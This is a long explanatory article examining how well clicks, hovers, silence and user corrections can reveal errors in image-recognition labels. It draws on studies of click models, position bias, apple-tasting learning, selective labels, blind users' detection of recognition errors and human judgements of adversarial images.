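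"Sky" has the opposite problem. Its meaning is fairly clear, and Belga's staff found it in 145 of the roughly 1,000 photographs they annotated for this concept. Yet the logs contained no clicks on the collection's photographs after queries with the word "sky". Related words such as "clouds" and "moon" led to 23 images, only about five of which showed the sky. People seldom search for a background, so a system could get this label wrong thousands of times without any clicks that would help detect the errors.

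Tsikrika and colleagues expected less noise in journalists' clicks because journalists search for pictures professionally. The general public's clicks may well be noisier.

### Useful for training, too weak for a verdict

The team then trained classifiers on these labels and tested them on 56,605 other photographs. For each concept, they counted how many of the 200 highest-ranked photographs were correct. The table shows two results for classifiers that used only the picture, not its caption.

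| Training labels | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 54% | 11% |
| Manual only | 13% | 47% |
| Both | 66% | 49% |

The rows with clicks show the result for each concept from the best of eight ways of selecting images. Tsikrika and colleagues could identify the best way only after the test, so these rows somewhat overstate how well clicks work. Across all concepts, classifiers trained on clicks alone did not beat those trained on manual labels when both used only the picture. When the classifiers used the captions instead, those trained on the cleaner sets of click labels did better than those trained on manual labels.

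Even very noisy labels could help. For Anderlecht, exact queries supplied 212 images, about 138 of them correct. A looser method supplied 1,458 images with a precision of only 0.15, or about 219 correct images. The classifier trained on the larger set had seven correct photographs in its top 200 instead of five, though both results are very poor. Additional images tended to improve a classifier if at least 60 per cent of them were correct.

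These classifiers were support vector machines, which neural networks have since largely replaced in image recognition. Alibaba's results from 2019 show that neural networks can also learn from clicks. In both cases, training can tolerate many wrong labels because it combines a large number of examples. But a precision of 0.15 is useless for a user check, where each image has to be judged separately. Better recognition after training on clicks therefore doesn't prove that clicks can identify individual errors.

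### Random walks on the click graph

In their test on adult pages, Szummer and Craswell made better use of the click graph than Tsikrika and colleagues did. They used a random walk, which weighs the connections, whereas Tsikrika and colleagues accepted every image that could be reached from the initial ones.

At each step, the probability of moving from item j to item k is the share of j's clicks that connect it to k:

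P(k | j) = C_jk / Σ_i C_ji

C_jk is the number of clicks that connect j and k. If all starting points are equally likely in advance, the chance that a walk ending at k began at i is:

P(start at i | end at k) = P(end at k | start at i) / Σ_m P(end at k | start at m)

Suppose each walk takes one step, and people reached a page from two queries. A known adult query had 100 clicks, 20 of them on this page, and a known clean query had 200 clicks, 10 of them on it. A walk reaches the page with a probability of 0.2 from the adult query and 0.05 from the clean one. The chance that it began at the adult query is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80 per cent.

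Longer walks add up the probabilities of all the routes between two items, so a single stray click counts for less than many separate connections. This is their advantage over copying the label of the nearest known item. A single round of ten-step walks labelled 78.7 per cent of the borderline cases correctly, nearly five points more than copying. The best version gained another 1.5 points by first estimating a label for every item in the network and then using these estimates in a second round to label the test items.

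The labels applied to the web pages where the images appeared, not to the images themselves, so a harmless portrait on a pornographic page would count as adult. The experiment therefore shows that clicks can help classify pages, but not how often they would lead to the correct label for an image.

Ten steps worked here, although two were too many for Club Brugge, partly because of the weighting and partly because of the class. In Craswell and Szummer's earlier study, 75 per cent of the retrieved images directly connected to a query were relevant, but most of those seven or more steps away were not. With one of their methods, 12 of 59 images were relevant at nine steps and none of four at thirteen. A walk that starts at a particular football club soon reaches other clubs, whereas one that starts at an adult query can pass through many subjects and still end at an adult page, as long as people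 who want one such page also click others.

Szummer and Craswell expect their method to work when a class corresponds to a particular user behaviour, and suggest weapons, alcohol, drugs and commercial intent as further candidates. This is plausible, but clicks may be useful for other classes too. At Belga, clicks after exact queries were very accurate for volleyball, which people can recognise by looking. People search for volleyball, as they do for adult content, but not for "sky". Classes tied to behaviour may have an advantage mainly when an image has few clicks of its own and the evidence has to come from further away in the network. Neither team compared both sorts of class on the same logs, so this is a guess.

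### Which errors matter

Some labels that are counted as errors are nearly correct. In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) use the example of a photograph of a mug with the official label "mug". The usual way of evaluating adversarial images counts both "cup" and "turnip" as errors, but they propose to count only "turnip", because "cup" is close enough in meaning. User signals would probably lead to a similar result, since a shopper who photographs a mug may well click on a result if the page shows cups, but will leave if it shows turnips.

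In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) measured how often people accept labels that count as errors on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. They asked five people about each photograph that ResNet-101, a neural network, had misclassified, and in 39.76 per cent of cases all five said the predicted class was "relevant" for the image. If four votes out of five are enough to make a label correct, the network's error rate falls from 22.69 to 9.47 per cent.

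The test was often too narrow. A photograph of an airliner also shows a wing, so "wing" is a true label even if the test counts only "airliner" as correct. But people were asked whether the labels were relevant, so they may have accepted some that were merely related to the picture. The result is good evidence that official error rates can overstate how often users would object, but weaker evidence that all the accepted labels were true.

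Closeness in meaning is also an imperfect guide to whether an error matters. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) counted how often attacks on pictures of several kinds of object produced a wrong label from the same broad group as the right one. For AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, this happened with 53.2 per cent of the manipulated pictures of containers and 59.7 per cent of those of wheeled vehicles, but only 20 per cent of those of equipment. A handbag and a sand bucket are both containers, so a rule that allows errors within a group would accept one in place of the other, though a shopper probably wouldn't.

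Road signs are a more serious example. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* counts every wrong label as a successful attack because any error may do harm in critical uses, such as when a system mistakes one road sign for another. Two speed limit signs are at least as similar as a mug and a cup, but confusing them can cause an accident.

How much an error matters depends on what people do with the label, and the users who provide the signals may not be the ones it harms. A shopper looking for something to put on a shelf won't mind if the shop has labelled a decorative cup as a mug. If the shop later uses the same label to recommend products for hot drinks, somebody else may use the cup for one and get burnt. The first shopper's click is not evidence that the label was safe to use in this way.

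## Unseen results, silent users and errors never shown

Clicks would leave most labels unchecked even if everyone agreed on what a click means, because most pictures get none. At the Belgian news agency, customers clicked little more than a third of the photographs in 101 days. The rest cannot safely be counted as rejected or accepted, because a missing reaction has several possible causes. Perhaps nobody looked at the picture, or somebody looked but had no need or time to respond. The system may also never have shown the picture to anyone who could have noticed a mistake in its label. This last case is the worst for a user check, because more traffic does not help.

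### Whether anybody looked

Models of clicking usually divide a click into two steps. The user has to examine the result, that is, actually look at it, and then has to find it worth clicking:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(clicked if examined)

A click depends on whether the user looks at a result and whether they then find it relevant. Whether they look depends largely on the result's place on the page. This is the main source of position bias, the tendency of results in some places to get more looks and clicks whatever their content. Only the user's judgement of relevance is of much use for judging the picture.

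A picture with a lower click rate can still do better among the users who saw it. Suppose a picture near the top of a page gets a click in 12 per cent of its displays and one further down gets a click in 4 per cent, and that users look at the upper place 80 per cent of the time and the lower place 20 per cent. Dividing each click rate by how often users look at that place gives 0.12 / 0.80 = 15 per cent for the upper picture and 0.04 / 0.20 = 20 per cent for the lower one.

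However, the correction is sensitive to errors in the estimate of how often users look at each place. If they actually look at the lower place 30 per cent of the time, the lower picture's corrected rate drops to about 13 per cent and the upper picture is ahead again. Such errors matter most for places where few people look.

A click log contains only the product of the two factors, and eye tracking is one way to separate them. Joachims and colleagues had students answer ten questions with Google and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29 students in one phase and 16 in another. The students looked at the top two results about equally often, and much less often at results they had to scroll to reach. Before clicking the first result, they had looked at the second in 57 per cent of cases and at the fifth in only 9 per cent. When someone clicks the first result, the lack of a click on the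 fifth is therefore almost useless as evidence.

The top result also got far more clicks than the second, although both got similar attention. It might have been better, so in the second phase the team secretly swapped the top two results for some students and asked judges which was more relevant. When students clicked only one of the two swapped results, they chose the upper one 15 times out of 16 if the judges preferred it, and still chose it 10 times out of 17 if the judges preferred the lower one. Joachims and colleagues suspect that the students trusted Google's ranking.

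These numbers are small, but they suggest a flaw in the simple model. If people trust the top result more, a result's position affects both factors, and dividing by the share of looks corrects too little. Clicks also depend on the neighbouring results. When the team reversed the whole list, the students chose results that the judges ranked lower.

An operator without an eye tracker can measure the effect of position by showing the same picture in different places. If users click it in 12 per cent of displays in the upper place and 3 per cent in the lower one, the upper place raises its click rate fourfold, whatever the mix of attention and trust behind the difference. This ratio is enough to compare two pictures, but it doesn't show how many people saw a picture and ignored it.

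Joachims and colleagues also tested a rule that does not require estimating which results users looked at. If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 5, the rule ranks 3 above 2, and 5 above 2 and 4, because people mostly read downwards and had probably seen the results they skipped. These rankings agreed with the judges in 80.8 per cent of cases, while two judges agreed with each other in 89.5 per cent. But the rule gives no information about results below the last click, and it only compares results, so the better of two pictures may still have the wrong label.

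### Pictures in a grid

Image search results fill a grid, so it is doubtful that people read them from top to bottom. *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model for Web Image Search* uses eye-tracking data from 40 people who each had 20 search tasks. About 40 per cent of the rows got fewer than two looks. When a person's next click or hover was in a different row, that row was higher up the page 32 per cent of the time. A user may therefore never have looked at an unclicked picture above a clicked one.

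Some pictures also attract attention wherever they are. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Vision Bias into Click Models for Image-oriented Search Engine*, add this "vision bias" to the examination model:

P(examined) = γ + (1 − γ) × σ

Here γ is the chance that the user looks because of the place, and σ is the chance that the picture's appearance attracts a look when the place does not. In the example above, the lower place had a γ of 0.2. If a brightly coloured picture there has a σ of 0.5, the chance that a user looks at it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A click rate of 4 per cent then means that less than 7 per cent of the people who saw the picture clicked on it, instead of 20 per cent.

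Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 3.25 million searches for memes on the Chinese video app Douyin. They measured the model's click predictions by perplexity, where 1 is perfect and 2 is no better than tossing a coin. Adding vision bias to a model that used only position lowered the perplexity from 1.412 to 1.381. For queries that occurred at most ten times in the training data, it fell much further, from 1.381 to 1.228. This is encouraging for recognition systems, which receive few user reactions to most photographs.

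But nobody tracked the users' eyes, so the model infers which pictures they looked at from the same clicks it is meant to explain. The team described each picture using a neural network it had first trained to predict clicks. The estimate of σ may therefore include some of what made a meme funny or relevant, and a check that corrects for σ could discount clicks made for good reasons. Ranking pictures by estimated relevance also improved much less than click prediction did, gaining about 2 to 3 per cent for rare queries.

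### Hovering

On a computer, the cursor's position gives some evidence of where people looked. O'Hare and colleagues report that in 2016 two of the three large American search engines enlarged a thumbnail when the user rested the cursor on it for a second or two. They propose a hover-through rate, the share of displays that lead to such a hover, and a "converted hover rate", the share of hovers followed by a click. The converted rate is a rough measure of P(clicked if examined), because someone who has enlarged a picture has probably seen it. It overestimates this probability for the average viewer, since people tend to enlarge pictures that already interest them.

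Hovers are far more common than clicks. In the 2017 search log analysed in *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model for Web Image Search*, about 62 per cent of 476,586 sessions had no click, but nearly 98 per cent had at least one hover. The table uses eye-tracking data to compare the two as evidence. It covers only pictures that people had looked at, and its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

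| Action | Relevant pictures | Irrelevant pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 7.2% | 0.8% | 9.2 |
| Hover | 39% | 27% | 1.4 |

The paper describes the chance of a hover on an irrelevant picture as low, but 27 per cent is not low. A click multiplies the odds that a picture is relevant by about nine and a hover by only 1.4, so it would take about six independent hovers to match one click. The log had about 20 hovers for every click, which could make up for each hover being weaker evidence if the hovers were independent, but they are not, because the cursor passes over some pictures on its way to others.

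Adding hovers to clicks improved the ranking of search results, but picture quality improved about twice as much as topical relevance. In one case, the model moved an unappealing picture of a banana to the top of the page, possibly because its colour differed from the pictures around it. Hovering therefore helps show that someone looked at a picture, but it is weak evidence that the label is right. It is also unavailable on phones, which have no cursor.

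Preview pages are more promising because the system can record which picture is on the screen and for how long. O'Hare and colleagues cite a study in which, after each click on a thumbnail, people used the "next" and "previous" buttons to browse an average of 17 more pictures in the enlarged view. Swiping through full-screen pictures on a phone provides much the same evidence.

A missing click is only slightly more informative when we know that the person looked at the picture. Of the pictures people looked at in the eye-tracking data, they did not click 93 per cent of the relevant ones and 99 per cent of the irrelevant ones. A missing click therefore multiplies the odds that a picture is irrelevant by only 1.07.

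### Agreement or a busy day

Some systems let users correct wrong labels and assume that any label left alone is right. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) considers an office where a classifier sorts items such as emails and the staff can relabel them. People who agree with a label do nothing, but so do people who are too busy to respond. If the system counts every silence as agreement, the mistakes that busy staff leave uncorrected will look as if they had been confirmed.

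SURF, the method they propose, therefore estimates how busy each user is. Let ε be the probability that a user ignores an item, and let π be the probability that the same user, when paying attention, would choose the classifier's label. Then:

P(no correction) = ε + (1 − ε) × π

For an attentive user who never makes mistakes, π is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Silence is then certain after a right label and has probability ε after a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the label is right by 1/ε. As an illustration, suppose a label has an even chance of being right. Silence from a user who ignores one item in ten raises that chance to 91 per cent, but if the user ignores nine in ten, it rises only to 53 per cent.

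The log does not record how busy people were, so SURF infers it. It estimates the correct labels from everyone's responses and the classifier's label, then uses these estimates to work out how often each user makes mistakes or ignores items. It repeats both steps until the results settle. A user who stays silent only about items that seem correct probably agrees with the labels, but one who also stays silent about items that other people's corrections have made doubtful is probably busy.

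Lockhart and colleagues tested this with simulated users and sets of 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. In one difficult case, the classifier was wrong half the time, and users ignored half the pictures and made mistakes on a quarter of the rest. With five users per picture, SURF recovered the correct label for 93.7 per cent of the pictures, compared with 61.6 per cent for a majority vote that counted silence as agreement.

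SURF can also make the labels less accurate. When the classifier was right 75 per cent of the time, the users were wrong 75 per cent of the time and all 15 of them responded to every picture, SURF got only 57.6 per cent of the labels right. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that SURF wrongly estimates how busy the users are in such cases.

SURF has a more basic problem with a shopper's photograph because it needs several people per picture, and only one person sees the result. It also needs repeated observations of the same people to learn their habits. Its simulated users ignore items at random, whereas a real shopper might correct "sand bucket" but not bother with "tote bag". Using an average rate of busyness would then overstate how likely silence about a small error is to mean agreement. The method seems better suited to a workplace or a shared photo collection than to a shop's customers.

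### Satisfied without a click

People may also do nothing because they already have what they came for. Someone who photographs a flower and reads "foxglove" has no need to click, even if the name is wrong.

How often people leave without clicking depends heavily on the design of the page, as recent evidence from text search shows. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed browsing data from 900 American adults. The data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked a standard result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI-written summary and 15 per cent of those without one. This comparison alone does not prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

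Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this by randomly assigning people who used Google in the Chrome browser to different versions of the results page. A browser extension removed the summaries for one group and left the page unchanged for another. PPC Land reports that a third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, and that each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that the experiment included over 1,000 users, and that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent and increased the number of searches without any click by 34.5 per cent.

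A check that raises an alarm when clicks fall would have raised one after this change, although no label had become less accurate. The drop in clicks cannot be counted as approval either, because MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* reports that the summaries did not make users more satisfied.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68 per cent of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. The figures for searches by photograph may be quite different. Still, anyone who uses clicks to monitor image labels should keep a random group of users on the old page whenever the design changes, so that they don't mistake the effect of the design for a change in accuracy.

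### Errors that reach nobody

A shopper who photographs a handbag sees the consequences of whatever label the system assigns, but errors in the shop's catalogue can stay hidden. If the system labels a catalogue picture of a handbag "sand bucket", people looking for bags never see it and so can't object. People looking for buckets will see it and ignore it, so the mistake may still come to light as a false positive for buckets. But if the system files the picture under "others", or in a class that people rarely search for, nobody may react at all. A wrongly flagged image in Yahoo's offensive-image filter stayed flagged for a similar reason.

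User signals are therefore much better evidence of false positives than of false negatives. Imagine a catalogue of 10,000 pictures. The system labels 1,000 of them "handbag", 950 correctly. If users reacted accurately to all 1,000, their reactions would establish that the precision is 95 per cent, but not how many handbags are among the other 9,000 pictures. If there are 150, the system has found 86 per cent of the handbags; if there are 950, it has found only half. People looking for handbags would react identically in both cases.

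*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave this problem a name. It describes a learner that receives the right answer only for items it accepts. The learner sees one apple at a time and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out only about the first kind. The same researchers published a longer version, *Apple tasting*, in 2000.

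*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions spam filters as a practical case. People notice spam in their inbox, but they often don't check the messages the filter removed. Similarly, when an image classifier decides what to show under "handbags", users can notice a wrong image among the results but are less likely to notice that a handbag is missing.

### The price of tasting

The remedy for a catalogue is to occasionally show people a picture that the system would otherwise leave out, and a short calculation gives the best rate. Suppose a learner that always found out the right answer would make at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives. Now suppose it judges T pictures with one-sided feedback, and has a small probability p of accepting each picture it would normally reject.

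The random acceptances cause at most p × T mistakes on average. A false negative stays hidden until a random acceptance reveals it, which takes 1/p attempts on average, so the hidden mistakes add up to about M₋/p. The sum of the two is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), and this leads to the bound that Raman and colleagues quote from the original work:

expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

With 10,000 pictures, M₊ = 20 and M₋ = 4 (illustrative figures), the learner should accept 2 per cent of the pictures it would otherwise reject. The bound is then 20 + 400 = 420 mistakes, compared with 24 if the learner always sees the right answer. With four times as many pictures, the bound rises to 820, but the bound per picture falls by about half, from 4.2 to 2.1 per cent.

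For some classes of rules, no learner can avoid the extra mistakes caused by partial feedback. Raman and colleagues proved that, when one of the rules available to the learner fits the data perfectly, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over T rounds either stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T. The √T case does not occur with full feedback.

The simplest example is a class with a single member. A learner with full feedback identifies that member after one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the learner can keep rejecting the same picture without finding out that this is a mistake, and its mistakes grow with √T. If the class instead contains everything except one item, one mistake is enough even with one-sided feedback, because a learner that accepts everything soon encounters the exception. One-sided feedback is therefore most harmful for rare classes, for which an operator also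 has the fewest examples.

In this model the apples arrive in a fixed order, but the owner of an image collection can choose which picture to test next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) studied this version in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* and found four possible rates: the number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pictures, grows roughly with the square root of that number, or grows in proportion to it. Choosing the order makes some classes easier, but the class with a single member still has the square-root rate.

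For example, suppose 10,000 pictures show 100 products, with 100 copies of each picture, and at most one product belongs to the class. Testing one copy for each product can lead to 100 mistakes. Rejecting a product untested also risks 100 mistakes, because all its copies would be wrongly rejected if it belonged to the class. The order of testing makes little difference because ruling out one product gives almost no information about the others.

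The tests do not have to be random. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that a deterministic learner can succeed whenever a randomised one can, although it makes somewhat more mistakes for some classes. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) includes a method that uses the learner's uncertainty to balance exploration against avoiding mistakes. This is sensible for improving a classifier, since errors are most likely among the pictures it is unsure about. But to find out how many errors there are, an operator also has to test pictures the system confidently rejects, and random selection is the simplest way to include them.

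### Judging a system by the cases it selected

Apple tasting is about learning as data come in. An operator with an old log has a related difficulty, the selective labels problem (here a "label" is the true outcome, not the class that a system assigns). *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, so their record is a poor basis for predicting how the others would have behaved.

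D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system usually come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

Unrepresentative data are commonly corrected by giving rare cases more weight. If a system shows a certain kind of picture only 2 per cent of the time, each reaction to it can count 50 times. But weighting cannot help with pictures that the system never shows. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the selection. They propose filling part of the gap with cases on which experts consistently agree. For a catalogue, this could mean recording landscapes as "not a handbag" without showing them to any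 shopper, which is reasonable unless the experts all make the same mistake.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which selected data are enough for an exact answer. One is that, among cases that look alike in the recorded data, selection does not depend on the true outcome. The other is that every kind of case has a real chance of being selected, which statisticians call overlap.

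In a courtroom the first condition is doubtful, because the judge may have noticed something that is not in the file. An image system meets it more easily, because its operator knows exactly which score led to each display. But the system usually fails the second condition completely, because it shows every picture above a certain score and gives those below it no chance of being shown.

Random display meets both conditions. If the operator gives each of the 9,000 excluded pictures a 2 per cent chance of selection, about 180 will be shown. If three of them are handbags, the estimate for the whole group is 3 × 50 = 150. Three finds are too few for a precise estimate, but without random selection the operator could not make one. The operator can also select borderline pictures more often and weight them less, as long as every picture has some chance of selection.

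### What the remedy costs users

Randomising what users see makes the page a little worse for some of them. The harm is small if the operator only wants to measure position bias, because swapping two neighbouring results still shows users pictures that the system rated highly. Showing pictures that the system rejected does more harm, since most of them don't belong there.

Under the examination model, putting such test pictures at the bottom of the page does not in itself reduce the number of clicks lost per look. That number depends only on how good the displaced result was, because a less visible place reduces looks and lost clicks in the same proportion. Take the two places from the first example again. In 100 displays, a test picture in the upper place gets 80 looks and displaces 12 clicks, or 15 clicks per 100 looks. In the lower place it gets 20 looks and displaces 4 clicks, or 20 per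 100 looks. An operator should therefore replace the weakest result rather than the least visible one, at least if lost clicks are the main concern.

However, a look does not show whether a picture is relevant. If the shop showed each of the 9,000 excluded pictures once in the upper place and people behaved as they did in the eye-tracking study, they would click 7.2 per cent of the relevant pictures they looked at and 0.8 per cent of the irrelevant ones. The 150 missed handbags would get 120 looks and about nine clicks, while the other 8,850 pictures would get 7,080 looks and about 55 clicks. Only one click in seven would be on a missed handbag, and the shop would lose about 1,080 clicks on the results it displaced. Real shoppers will behave somewhat differently, but the imbalance is so large that clicks on randomly displayed pictures look like a poor way to find individual false negatives.

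An audit sample, a random set of pictures that people label carefully, provides more information each time someone looks at a picture. If trained annotators examine the 180 pictures, they can judge every one, and no shopper has to see a sand bucket among the handbags. The shop has to pay the annotators but doesn't lose clicks. With private photographs, users would also lose some privacy, because strangers would have to look at their pictures. A photo app can avoid this by asking the owner, as Google Photos does when it suggests that two groups of pictures show the same person.

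## Whether the user can recognise the mistake

Google Photos can prompt the owner of a picture to say who is in it because the owner usually knows. Every user check depends on the user being able to identify what is in the picture better than the system can. That seems a safe assumption with the handbag, since the shopper can see the bag, knows what a handbag is and has no reason to accept "sand bucket". But some users cannot see the picture, some can see it but don't know what it shows, and some would have given the right answer if the system had not suggested a wrong one.

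### Users who cannot see the picture

Blind people use recognition apps to tell products apart, read packaging and find out what is in a photograph. Screen readers also read out descriptions of pictures on websites. Most people who hear these descriptions cannot see the pictures, and sighted visitors are not shown the descriptions, so hardly anybody can compare the two.

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many recognition mistakes blind and low-vision users notice. Twelve participants used a phone app at home to identify 15 grocery products, which included Coca-Cola, Diet Coke and two flavours of the same canned drink. They photographed each product in two rounds, heard a label each time, and said whether it was right and how certain they were. The table gives the average number of trials per person.

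| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 21.83 | 3.67 |
| Participant rejected it | 0.83 | 3.17 |

Participants missed about half of the errors, but their rejections were still good evidence. A rejected label was wrong 79 per cent of the time, although the app was wrong in only about one trial in four. Based on these averages, a rejection multiplies the odds of an error by about 13, while an acceptance multiplies the odds that the label is right by only 1.8.

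Asking users how certain they were would not have helped much. They were certain or very certain in 90 per cent of the trials in which they accepted a correct label, and in 84 per cent of those in which they accepted a wrong one. Practice did not help either. Participants noticed 51 per cent of errors in the first round and 46 per cent in the second, though they decided faster in the second. Eight of the 12 nevertheless denied that errors were hard to identify.

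Participants did better when they had information that the camera lacked. The broth felt more liquid than the diced tomatoes, so one participant could tell that the app had confused the two. Another noticed a mistake only when the app gave the same flavour for two different cans. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke cans feel alike, so touch did little to help participants tell them apart.

That app used an older kind of neural network. In a later study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in daily life for two weeks. About 8 per cent of its initial descriptions contained false details. The share was higher for answers to follow-up questions, at 122 of 549 (22 per cent), and reached 35 per cent for questions about text. Many of these errors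 were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg of a medicine.

Participants gave low trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated, or 6 per cent. The difference between this and the 22 per cent suggests that many errors went unnoticed, but it is not a count of them, because the 6 per cent covers whole entries and the 22 per cent covers single answers. Low ratings typically came from people who had acted on an answer immediately or asked a sighted person. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend then saw the mould.

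Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because earlier answers had been accurate. Users had often been sceptical in a previous study by some of the same researchers, which used a weaker captioning model.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) asked 20 blind or low-vision raters and 20 sighted raters to judge answers about photographs from human experts and two models, GPT-4V and Gemini. Blind raters found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1, but sighted raters who could see the photographs marked Gemini down for incorrect information. Blind raters trusted Gemini's short answers partly because they expressed doubt less often than those from the experts and GPT-4V.

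According to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), most platforms offer blind users little help in understanding errors, such as confidence scores or several likely descriptions. Users may also think a model is inaccurate when the problem is a slow connection, so a repeated attempt is a less reliable sign of a wrong label. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites more encouraging work in which blind people explored images by touch, in several layers, and became more sceptical of AI errors than they were with captions alone.

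### Users who do not know the answer

Someone who photographs a flower to learn its name cannot tell by looking that the name they get is wrong, so Pl@ntNet gives newcomers' votes little weight. People who are skilled at describing pictures also need to know the object. Huh and colleagues hired 20 people who had experience describing images for blind users, and these experts spent almost four minutes on each question. Of 370 questions that most crowd workers had been able to answer, the experts left 61 unanswered because they did not know the particular object. Each question had gone to ten crowd workers but only one expert, and a group of ten is more likely to include someone who has seen the product before.

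How much a user needs to know depends on how specific the label is. The 1,000 classes in ImageNet include "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which few people could confirm. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) merged some of these classes into six familiar ones, such as "dog" and "cat", so that they could test ordinary people on ImageNet pictures. A user check could merge labels in the same way and count a reaction as evidence for "dog" but not for the breed. A shopper's click may support "handbag" but not the name of the particular handbag.

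People may also notice an error in a specific label but let it pass. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said an app sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but not "wrong enough to call it wrong".

### The pull of a suggested label

A wrong label can also change the answer of somebody who would have done better alone. To measure this, an operator needs a comparison group that answers without a suggestion:

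pull = P(user gives the wrong label | system suggests it) − P(user gives the wrong label | no suggestion)

Suppose 100 people see an unusual tote bag and name it themselves, and five call it a bucket. Another 100 see the label "bucket" first, and 25 agree with it. Seeing the label then accounts for about 20 of those 25 agreements. If a log contained only the second group, all 25 would look like independent confirmations. Developers could measure the label's effect by hiding it from a random group of users until they have typed their own.

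The label people choose also depends on the alternatives they are offered. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers showed people ten computer-generated patterns that a neural network had assigned to familiar classes with more than 99 per cent confidence. The network labelled one pattern, which had a fluorescent orange curve, a "volcano". People had to choose one of four labels for each pattern. When the three alternatives were random, they picked the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. Another group, given alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano, picked the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

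The patterns and the network's labels were the same for both groups. Half of the first group's answers matched the network, largely because the other options fitted even worse. A correction menu can have the same effect. If a shop offers "bucket", "shoe" and "lamp" for a photograph of a tote bag, some shoppers will choose "bucket" because it is the closest option, and the log will record agreement with a wrong label. Some of these shoppers would choose an option such as "none of these" if the menu included one.

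A description has a similar influence when it is the only one people hear. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. Participants got one description for some images and nine each for others, three from each of three models. The nine came either as a list or as a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

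| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined summary | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions also contain more claims to object to, so the numbers in the first column are not detection rates. But the additional reports were mostly correct. With the summaries, participants correctly identified 63 false claims, compared with seven when they had single descriptions, while the number of correct claims they reported as false rose only from five to 13. Almost all the reports about multiple descriptions were based on contradictions between them, so this method can't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

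Both experiments used images that were hard to interpret. A suggested label would probably influence people much less if the image were a clear photograph of a handbag.

### Do images that fool models fool people?

People would be especially useful for checking adversarial images if they still saw what the images show. Three well-known studies have tested this using different tasks, and their results are easy to misread.

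In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to "think like a machine". Five of their eight experiments used "fooling" images rather than altered pictures of real things. Fooling images are patterns that depict nothing in particular but that a network assigns to a class such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Participants saw a pattern and guessed which label the network had given it. In one version, they instead answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels, and about 90 per cent of them matched the network more often than chance would predict.

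The 90 per cent figure is the share of participants who counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of images on which people agreed with it. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser can expect one match, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would pass this test. They reanalysed the data to measure how often the average participant chose the network's label.

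| Task | Agreement with the network | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling image, two labels | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling image, guess the network's label out of 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling image, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digit, original digit not allowed | 16% | 11% |
| Altered 3D object, two labels | 60% | 50% |

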